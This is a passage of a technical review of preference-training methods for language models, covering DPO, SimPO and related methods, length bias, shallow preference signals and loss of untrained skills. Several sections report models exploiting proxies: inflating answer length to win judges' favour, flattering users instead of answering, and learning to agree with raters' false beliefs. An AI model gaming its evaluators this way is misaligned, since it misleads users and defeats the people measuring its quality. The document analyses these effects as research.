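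The length imbalance in the data was mild, but the reward models depended strongly on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the two responses in each pair during training. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, the reward model had mostly scored the longer response higher, including in pairs it confidently got wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have taught it to reward length.

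Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges' bias toward longer answers cannot fully explain this. They preferred the longest of eight SFT answers only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

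Balancing the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often worked on only one dataset. On Stack, PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, and judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Corrections for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some newer reward models penalize verbosity.

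### How DPO lengthens answers

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same problem in DPO, which uses no separate reward model. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on two datasets in which preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β, which let the model drift further from its starting point, gave longer answers.

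*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the DPO gradient, which encourages verbosity when preferred answers are systematically longer. A simplified example shows how a small difference can have a large effect. Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each token, which gives an average length of 100 tokens. If training halves that chance, the average doubles to 200, but the log-probability of continuing rises by only about 0.005 at each position. If a preferred answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, its log-probability therefore rises by about 0.10 relative to the rejected answer's. This gain is small, but it recurs in every pair where the preferred answer is longer.

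The KL divergence between the two versions of this model is only about 0.31 per answer, so a KL penalty does little to prevent the doubling.

Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers sampled from the trained models. A developer who checks for length bias only on the preference data could miss it.

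### Summed and averaged log-ratios

DPO adds up the log-ratio over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can earn a high implicit reward from many tiny increases. The alternative is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a 1-billion-parameter model, describes DPO training with this average and β = 5. The larger β compensates for the smaller values that averaging produces. The table compares the two rewards for a pair of invented answers.

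| Answer | Tokens | Average log-ratio | Summed log-ratio | DPO reward, β = 0.1 | Averaged reward, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If training raises the log-probability of each token in a short answer by three times as much as in a long answer with four times as many tokens, DPO still gives the long answer the higher reward, because it adds up these gains over all tokens. Averaging the gains per token would give the short answer the higher reward.

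According to *Limite 1B*, dividing by length removes the bias. The stopping example suggests that this holds for long answers but not for short ones. Halving the chance of stopping lowers the log-probability of the end-of-answer token by 0.69, and averaging spreads that loss over more tokens in a longer answer. For a preferred answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 80, the change raises the margin by about 0.010 under DPO and 0.009 with averaging. For answers of 500 and 480 tokens, the increase is still 0.010 under DPO but only 0.0003 with averaging.

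### Length and model size

In their 2024 study of over-optimization in Pythia models, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether smaller models depend more on length. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from each trained model and fitted the regression

log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = γ̂·|y| + ε,

where |y| is the number of tokens, γ̂ is the fitted slope and ε is whatever length does not explain. They then compared R², the share of variation that length accounts for, across model sizes and checkpoints. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. At every size, it was also higher when the KL budget was smaller.

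They hypothesize that limited capacity favours simple features. A small model may be unable to represent what makes a summary accurate, and a model kept close to its reference may be unable to change enough to do so. Both can still learn that longer summaries tend to be preferred.

The regression's R² measures how closely the log-ratio tracks length, so it does not show how long the answers are or whether length made them worse.

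Length and implicit reward would correlate somewhat even if training had taught the model nothing about length. On a model's own answers, the expected log-ratio at each position equals the KL divergence at that position, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also notes that KL accumulating over long sequences entangles length with the implicit reward. Suppose the KL is 0.05 per token and answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50. If the positions are independent, R² is about 0.38, well within the range Park and colleagues measured. At 0.1 per token, it is about 0.56.

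The 1-billion-parameter model drifted further than the others at the same β, so accumulation alone could have raised its R². But if accumulation were the cause, R² should also be lower at smaller KL budgets, and Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite, so their hypothesis remains plausible. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on pairs in which length and quality are independent, then compare how much their answers lengthen.

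### Length-regularized DPO

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts a charge of α per token from the reward before deriving DPO. The best policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β).

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by e^−0.1, or about 0.90. An answer with 50 more tokens needs a reward 0.5 higher to make up for them. The same derivation as for DPO then gives the loss

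L = −log σ( margin + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ).

The added term is positive when the preferred answer is longer, so the loss attributes part of the preference to length. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the term equals 1, and the pair's initial weight in the gradient drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred therefore have more influence on training.

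At the same β, regularization made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. Regularized models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on the dialogues and almost 15% higher on the summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a related method shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

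Length may also explain why DPO often seems to finish learning early. In a dialogue run at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of the data. Its win rate peaked there, but length and KL kept growing. The regularized run improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers but failed to learn subtler features.

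Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length did not cure over-optimization when they applied the same correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on Reddit summaries, over a range of KL budgets. The correction shifted the curve, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and they say the correction may even have made over-optimization worse. At low KL, the regularized model did worse than ordinary DPO. These findings are compatible with the dialogue result, because the regularized dialogue run had drifted less than 40% as far as its ordinary counterpart and may not have reached the point of decline.

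### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log-probability of an answer as its reward. Their loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where γ is a target for the gap between the two rewards. They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred answer's average log-probability must be 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's before the pair's weight in the gradient falls to one half.

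Dividing by length matters more in SimPO than in DPO, because SimPO has no reference model to cancel the effect of length at the start of training. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Their summed log-probabilities are −200 and −100, so an undivided reward would rank the preferred answer far below the rejected one. To correct this, training would have to greatly raise the probability of long text. DPO avoids the problem because both log-ratios start at zero, and SimPO avoids it because both averages start at −1.

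Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. "Base" means a base model after SFT.

| Training | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
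| SimPO, γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 | – | – |
| SimPO, not divided by length | 11.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

Without the division, the models wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. Length regularization brought only small and inconsistent gains over DPO.

SimPO's advantage over DPO probably does not come from shorter answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods produced answers of almost equal length, both slightly shorter than the starting model's. So DPO does not always lengthen answers as much as it did in Park and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the preference pairs here consisted of the model's own answers.

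Average log-probability is not fully independent of length either. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was close to the SFT model's. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) offers a likely reason for the remaining correlation. In the reasoning data it examined, tokens near the end of an answer had higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning, which raised the average for longer answers.

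The length-controlled benchmark has a similar weakness. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed, a range about as large as SimPO's lead over DPO. Length is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though, because answer lengths were similar on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and SimPO scored higher on Arena-Hard in all four settings. SimPO also has no explicit penalty on drift, and Meng and colleagues warn that training could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate.

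### Style, format and agreement

A penalty on length leaves other shortcuts available. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects optimization pressure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an explicit formula for whatever it penalizes, and empty confidence and flattery are harder to express as a formula than token count. Bullet points and emojis can also sway judgements of quality. The stock openings and menus of options in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiments were shortcuts of this kind, though in a larger model.

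Agreement with the user can do more damage, because a rater who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that repeats it. Training on that pair teaches the model both the error and the habit of agreeing. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement with a user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preferences.

Weak evidence about style in a very small model comes from a Stanford student project. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025), in *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A larger model wrote new preferred answers for UltraFeedback in an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic style, while the rejected answers stayed the same. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original base model on 50 prompts:

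| Training | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 82% |
| SFT, then DPO on ordinary UltraFeedback | 82% |
| SFT, then DPO on authoritative answers | 54% |
| SFT, then DPO on persuasive answers | 40% |
| SFT, then DPO on sycophantic answers | 26% |

The sycophantic model often praised the user instead of answering the question. The small number of prompts cannot explain such large drops, but the runs differed in more than style. The stylized runs used β = 0.0075 and stopped after 100 steps, because longer training produced degenerate text, while the ordinary run used β = 0.1 and two passes through the data. The preferred and rejected answers in the stylized pairs also came from different models, so the model could also have learned from differences other than style. The project tested flattery rather than agreement with false beliefs.

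### Learning from the first half of an answer

Reward models may also take a shortcut by relying on only part of an answer to judge its quality. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut every answer in a preference dataset to its first half or less. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on the shortened pairs and tested the models on RewardBench, which uses full answers.

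| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 55.6% |

DPO gave a similar result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.5% to 24.9% after training on full answers, and to 25.2% after training on only the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%. In a separate comparison, an 8-billion-parameter DPO model differed most from its reference model in the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

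An answer that starts well is likely to continue well, so an informative opening is not necessarily a shortcut. The cuts were also proportional, so an answer twice as long as the other stayed twice as long. Cutting both to the same number of tokens would have removed any length cue. With the first 40% of the Skywork answers, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat, large changes that were not visible in overall accuracy.

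### Learning from wrong answers

In *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), DPO improved a model's maths accuracy even when the preference pairs favoured wrong solutions over right ones. The study used an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model. Lee, Zhou and colleagues sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and built four sets of pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the set, and correct over incorrect worked best.

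This experiment does not establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. If neither solution in a correct-over-correct pair was systematically better, the pairs contained no consistent difference in quality to learn from. Some of the gain may come from an effect common to all four sets, such as a change in format or length. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which tends to raise every score a little.

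Another experiment further supports their conclusion. They paired solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model, and a language-model judge rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning. The most reliable way to choose training pairs was by the gap in step coherence, which is how well each step follows from the one before. On hard maths problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap on any one aspect gave results within 0.65 percentage points of training on all 16,500. But the researchers did not test random subsets of the same size, so the similar results may partly reflect that 5,000 pairs were enough, however they were chosen. The experiment also did not control for length and layout, which may have differed between the two models' solutions.

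## Loss of skills the preference data did not cover

Preference training also changes a model's answers to prompts unlike any in the training pairs, because different skills rely on the same weights. In experiments on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, effects have ranged from a gain of nearly 9 points on school maths to a loss of 30 points on a simple labelling task.

### Gradient interference

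Let θ stand for all the weights and η for the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on the preference loss L_pref moves the weights by −η∇L_pref. To first order, the loss on some other task then changes by

ΔL_task ≈ −η · ⟨∇L_task, ∇L_pref⟩.

The other task improves when the inner product of the two gradients is positive and gets worse when it is negative. With a million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so accidental overlaps are small, and they tend to cancel over many steps. Lasting damage requires an overlap that stays negative, as might happen when every preference pair rewards long prose and the other task needs a one-word reply.

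For a skill the model has already mastered, the task's gradient is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. The second-order term then matters most:

ΔL_task ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ,

where Δθ is the total movement of the weights and H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the task's loss curves. Near a minimum this term cannot be negative, so moving the weights either way along a sensitive direction does harm. Moving them ten times as far does a hundred times the damage.

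Researchers can measure the overlap between gradients directly. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains a model with DPO on one objective and then on another, and during the second stage compares the current gradient with the gradient of the earlier objective on a fixed batch. The pattern of forgetting depended on how the two objectives were related. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates which directions general skills depend on, using gradients from small reference datasets for skills such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness.

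*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting in SFT mainly to "confident conflicts", positions where the model is nearly certain of one token but the training answer contains another. Leaving these positions out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting in a pilot experiment. The paper attributes the damage to large gradients, which seem to be only part of the reason. For an equally improbable target token, the gradient on the logits is at most about 1.4 times as large when one rival token holds all the remaining probability as when thousands share it. The distance the weights must move for the target to overtake a confident rival probably matters more. Confident conflicts are rare in a model's own answers, so an SFT term on another model's answers could harm other skills even while it keeps the preferred answers probable.

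### The alignment tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, applies a similar idea to hidden states instead of weights. Let v be the direction in which a hidden state moves as the model becomes safer, and c the direction in which the score on some task rises fastest. Both have length 1, and α is the angle between them. Young defines the tax rate for the task as

τ = ⟨v, c⟩² = cos² α.

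With several tasks, τ is the squared length of v's projection onto the subspace that their directions span. A KL penalty limits how far the hidden state can move, and Young approximates this limit as a maximum distance B. The largest safety gain that leaves the tasks unchanged is then B√(1 − τ). At an angle of 60°, τ is 0.25, and the model can still make 87% of the safety gain possible without protecting the task.

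Squaring the cosine discards its sign, which determines whether the task gets better or worse. Moving the full distance along v raises the task's score by 0.5B at 60° and lowers it by 0.5B at 120°, yet τ is 0.25 in both cases. By Young's formula, the safety and capability gains are equal at α = 0, so both rise together, although Young describes this as a case in which any safety gain reduces capability. The two conflict at angles near 180°. The tax rate therefore indicates how strongly safety training could affect a task, but predicting harm also requires the sign of ⟨v, c⟩.

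Young also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models grow. Unrelated skills overlap by accident because a hidden state has a limited number of dimensions, d. If the skills' directions are random, m unrelated skills add about m/d to the tax. For 100 skills, that is about 0.10 at d = 1,024 and 0.02 at d = 4,096. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves remains at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation.

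Young ran no experiments. The theory is consistent with several earlier findings, but Young does not count these as evidence, because any model with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them. One comes from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, which removes the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) tested a related overlap score on the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on other tasks makes a model less safe. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not. A direct test of Young's theory would measure the angles before safety training and compare them with the skills lost afterwards. The theory would also have to be extended to cover preferences about style or helpfulness, which may not correspond to a single direction.

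### Yuan's test of three structured tasks

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured how much Qwen3.5-4B's performance fell on specific tasks involving US company filings after preference training. LoRA adapted 8 of the model's 32 layers, training 1.57 million weights, or 0.034% of the total. The training loss combined DPO on length-averaged log-probabilities (β = 0.5) with an SFT term of weight 0.5. Each run lasted 180 updates of eight pairs, about 2.6 passes through the training data, and Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds.

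The 647 preference pairs, of which Yuan held back 98 for testing, were of two kinds:

- **Style (447 pairs):** the preferred answer was an analysis of about 200 words. The rejected answer was about half as long, and GPT-4o-mini had stripped out its numbers, dates and section references.
- **Tool choice (200 pairs):** the two answers were identical calls to a software tool, except that the rejected one named the wrong tool.

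Yuan then tested three skills on 160 questions each. Extraction required returning a company's ticker symbol, a section and a filing date in JSON, a structured text format. Tool calls also required JSON and were the only skill the preference pairs covered. Routing required replying with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

An ordinary significance test can miss a real loss when there is too little data. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which counts a skill as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within ±5 points, or eight questions. The intervals for variation between seeds and variation between questions both had to pass, and at least seven of the eight seeds had to stay within the bounds individually. Yuan fixed these rules before running six of the eight seeds, although no outside registry confirms the dates.

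| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| Tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed the test, but tool calls narrowly failed it because one interval extended past −5. Across the eight seeds, the models got 45 tool calls wrong that the starting model had got right. In 35 of these, they chose the right tool but gave the wrong ticker. The preference pairs had contrasted only tool names, so most of the new errors were in the ticker, which the pairs did not directly train.

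### Invented labels and partial recovery

Routing accuracy fell in every seed, ending between 48.8% and 76.9%. Yuan divided the errors into replies with the wrong valid label and replies with none of the five valid labels. The table gives averages over the eight seeds.

| Preference margin | Correct | Wrong valid label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (step 20) | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
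| 1.09 | 81.6% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| 6.73 (end) | 63.6% | 25.8% | 10.6% |

Near a margin of 3, the models began to invent routing labels outside the permitted set, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These labels had the right form, capital letters joined by underscores, but their words came from the question.

Accuracy then recovered by about 5 points, entirely because the models invented fewer labels. The share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, so the models' ability to route questions did not recover. Forcing the model to choose one of the five labels would eliminate the invented ones, but even if every affected reply became correct, final accuracy would reach only about 74%.

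### What caused the routing loss

More than 96% of the preference margin came from making rejected answers less likely. At the end of training, the preferred answers' average log-probability per token was within about 0.05 of its starting value, while the rejected answers' had fallen by 14.2. This does not identify the cause of the damage, because DPO's training towards preferred answers, its training away from rejected ones, and the SFT term all changed the same weights. The squeezing effect could have spread the suppression of rejected answers to routing labels, but the SFT term's repeated training on long prose could also have caused the damage.

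Yuan did not run the same training without the SFT term, and acknowledges that this leaves the cause unresolved. A run with only the SFT term would be just as useful. If routing still fell by 30 points, the preference loss would not be needed to explain the drop. Another useful check would be to raise the learning rate gradually, because it was at its full value from the first update and routing had already lost 8.6 points by step 20.

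Yuan suggests that the damage depends on how much a task's answer format differs from the long prose that most preference pairs rewarded. A bare label differs most, which fits the routing result. But extraction also requires a short, rigid answer, and the model retained that skill without any extraction pairs. Familiar content may have helped, since at least 81 of the 160 extraction questions shared a company and filing section with the preference data.

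The way Yuan prepared the starting model suggests another explanation. The LoRA weights were first trained with SFT on 862 examples, including 276 tool calls and 130 routing labels but no answers in the extraction format. DPO then trained the same weights further and may have overwritten the routing skill, while the tool pairs may have preserved the tool-call skill and extraction may have relied mainly on the frozen weights. This would produce the observed order of losses. Testing the original model without the LoRA weights would show how much each skill depended on them.

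### Scoring and numerical precision

Near a margin of 3, extraction accuracy was 98.8% when Yuan counted answers such as "1" as equivalent to "Item 1" in the key. An exact-match scorer had given an average of 61.6%, which made extraction appear to collapse too, but most of the apparent errors were mismatches of this kind. Yuan found the problem in pilot runs and set the new scoring rule before the main experiment.

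The corrected score shows that the model still found the right section. But both scores matter when a small model's output feeds other software, because a program that accepts only "Item 1" would fail on "1". This change of form still affected 9% of answers at the end of training.

Correct answers also became less probable, though this did not always cause visible errors. Their average log-probability per token fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. Yuan's tests always took the most likely token, so a correct token could become much less probable and still be chosen. On extraction, answers with the wrong section or company lost two to three and a half times as much log-probability as the correct ones, so the correct answers' lead grew.

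The size of the margin depended on numerical precision. To save memory, training stored the frozen weights in 4-bit form. Yuan then attached the same LoRA weights to the original 16-bit model and measured the margins again:

| Training pairs | Margin at 4 bits | Margin at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.12 | 2.95 |
| Style | 8.12 | 2.47 |
| Tool choice | 4.92 | 4.02 |

A typical token in a rejected answer had become more than a million times less likely in the 4-bit model, compared with about 375 times less likely in the 16-bit model. The order of the two kinds of pair was also reversed. Yuan measured task accuracy only at 4 bits, so the dangerous region near a margin of 3 was shown only for that setting.

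### Six methods on three models

Yuan tested one training objective on one model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that already followed instructions. They trained with LoRA for one pass through versions of UltraFeedback. This report has not yet described two of the methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers labelled good or bad. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines an SFT loss on the preferred answer with a penalty that lowers the odds of the rejected one, and uses no reference model.

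GPT-5.4-mini scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories, with a maximum score of 10:

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

No method except ORPO changed an average score by more than 0.3, but some categories moved further. On SmolLM3-3B, DPO raised reasoning from 5.35 to 5.80 but lowered writing from 3.80 to 2.90. Coding on the same model fell from 4.75 to between 3.70 and 4.10 under every method except SimPO. All five coding drops are measured against the same baseline score, so an unusually high baseline result could explain them all. Each model had only 80 scored turns across eight categories, so changes of half a point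 are weak evidence.

### Whether tuning explains ORPO's collapse

ORPO's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate for DPO, SimPO and KTO, with the same effective batch size and number of passes. Sinha and colleagues report no search for the best rate for each method, so their results cannot establish that ORPO is inherently more harmful.

However, the higher learning rate seems unlikely to explain the whole collapse. Yuan trained a model of similar size with LoRA at ten times that rate (5 × 10⁻⁵), and two of the three skills barely declined. SmolLM3-3B lost only 0.14 points under the same ORPO settings as Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's scores also fell in every category, with maths dropping from 8.25 to 2.75 and writing from 6.70 to 1.70. This pattern suggests that the model rarely gave usable replies, which a formatting fault in its training text could also cause. Running ORPO at several learning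 rates and reading the model's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

The low learning rate used for the other methods also complicates the comparison. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is very small for LoRA, so some models may have kept their skills because they changed little. SimPO, for example, left Llama's internal measurements almost unchanged.

Those measurements came partly from linear probes, simple classifiers that distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the model's hidden states. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best probe's accuracy was 84.4% before training, 80.3% after DPO, 78.6% after ORPO and 95.8% after KTO. DPO reduced probe accuracy nearly as much as ORPO, yet the DPO model's MT-Bench score rose slightly. KTO greatly improved probe accuracy without improving the MT-Bench score. A change in how clearly a model represents preferences therefore does not reliably indicate whether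 it has lost skills.

Sinha and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tracked one prominent feature in each model. After ORPO, this feature was much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B but not in SmolLM3-3B, matching the pattern of score drops. They did not test the effect of altering the feature, so its weakening could be a cause or a symptom of the damage.

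### Maths gains from training on advice

Training on an unrelated task can also improve a skill. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DPO and GRPO to train three small models to ignore irrelevant personal details when giving advice. For example, an assistant that remembers a user is young or disabled might let this influence its reasoning about a workplace dispute. The team then tested the models on school maths (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and the share of instructions they followed (IFEval). The table shows one version of each method.

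| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 44.9% | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | GRPO | 50.8% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | DPO | 53.3% | 55.3% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | None | 83.4% | 90.9% | 70.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | GRPO | 79.2% | 92.3% | 70.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | DPO | 87.1% | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 93.9% | 94.2% | 69.7% |
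| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 93.4% | 94.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO | 93.7% | 94.2% | 68.0% |

Training with the same GRPO reward raised Gemma2-2B's maths accuracy by 5.9 points but lowered its general knowledge score by 5.3. Phi-4-mini lost 4.2 points in maths and gained 1.4 in general knowledge, so testing either model on only one of these skills would have been misleading.

DPO improved maths on the two models with the most room to improve, though a change in answer format may explain much of the improvement. Before training, Fang and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite both answers in each pair so that the reasoning came first and the final answer followed separately. Gemma2-2B gained 8.4 points on maths from DPO with the rewritten pairs, 7.6 more than from DPO with the originals. Rewriting also changed the quality of the answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of format.

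Instruction following fell by up to 5.4 points across all six DPO runs, including three that also used ordinary preference pairs. A model that has learned one fixed layout may be less likely to adopt another, though the experiment did not test this directly. A language model judged the answers on all three benchmarks, and Fang and colleagues excluded those for which its judgment was uncertain. They also report noticeable variation between repeated evaluations, particularly on MMLU-Redux, so the small differences deserve little weight.

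### Format, distance, learning rate and method

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Training | Weights trained | Learning rate | Passes | SFT loss | Largest reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, DPO | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 | Yes | 30 points on routing |
| Sinha and colleagues, DPO | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | No | 0.14 out of 10 on average |
| Sinha and colleagues, ORPO | LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | Yes | 4.21 out of 10 on average |
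| Fang and colleagues, DPO | All | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | No | 5.4 points on instructions |

A higher learning rate probably causes more damage, since larger weight changes are more likely to disturb other skills. But Fang and colleagues trained every weight for three passes at the same learning rate as the ORPO runs and saw no collapse, so learning rate alone does not explain why some models were damaged and others were not.

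The format of the training answers fits more of the results. Reasoning before answering helps with maths, so training on that format can improve maths even when the training questions are about personal advice. Training on long analytical prose gives a model no practice in replying with a single label. Extraction is the clearest exception, because its accuracy did not fall even though its answers have little in common with the format of most training answers.

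Distance from the training data is similarly limited as an explanation. UltraFeedback covers a broad range of requests, so MT-Bench questions are fairly close to what Sinha and colleagues trained on, and most of their methods did little harm. Routing was far from Yuan's preference data, and performance on it got much worse. But the maths problems in Fang and colleagues' tests were also far from the advice questions they trained on, and maths performance often improved.

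The two most severe skill losses came from objectives that included an SFT term on preferred answers. *CapTrack* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this term. It found in a controlled comparison that DPO caused substantially less forgetting than fine-tuning directly on example answers. The SFT term cannot be sufficient on its own to cause such losses, because ORPO barely changed SmolLM3-3B and Yuan's training left extraction intact. It may still weaken unrelated skills while keeping preferred answers probable. Repeating Yuan's runs with different weights on the SFT term, including zero, would measure that effect.

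## Whether small size makes the damage worse

The belief that preference training harms small models more than large ones goes back to two Anthropic papers from 2021 and 2022. Later experiments found damage in some small models and almost none in others. The main comparisons between sizes also varied something else, such as the training data source or the scoring method, so they do not establish that small size itself makes the damage worse.

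### Early results from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Both papers tested seven model sizes between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested prompting rather than preference training. They placed 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of Python programming, this prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models. Prompting does not change a model's weights, so these results don't measure damage from training.

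*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports average accuracy over seven tests of knowledge and language. With no worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the two largest. HumanEval scores followed the same pattern in models already fine-tuned on Python code. Bai and colleagues describe the losses in small models as severe and warn that research on small models alone could give a wrong picture of large ones.

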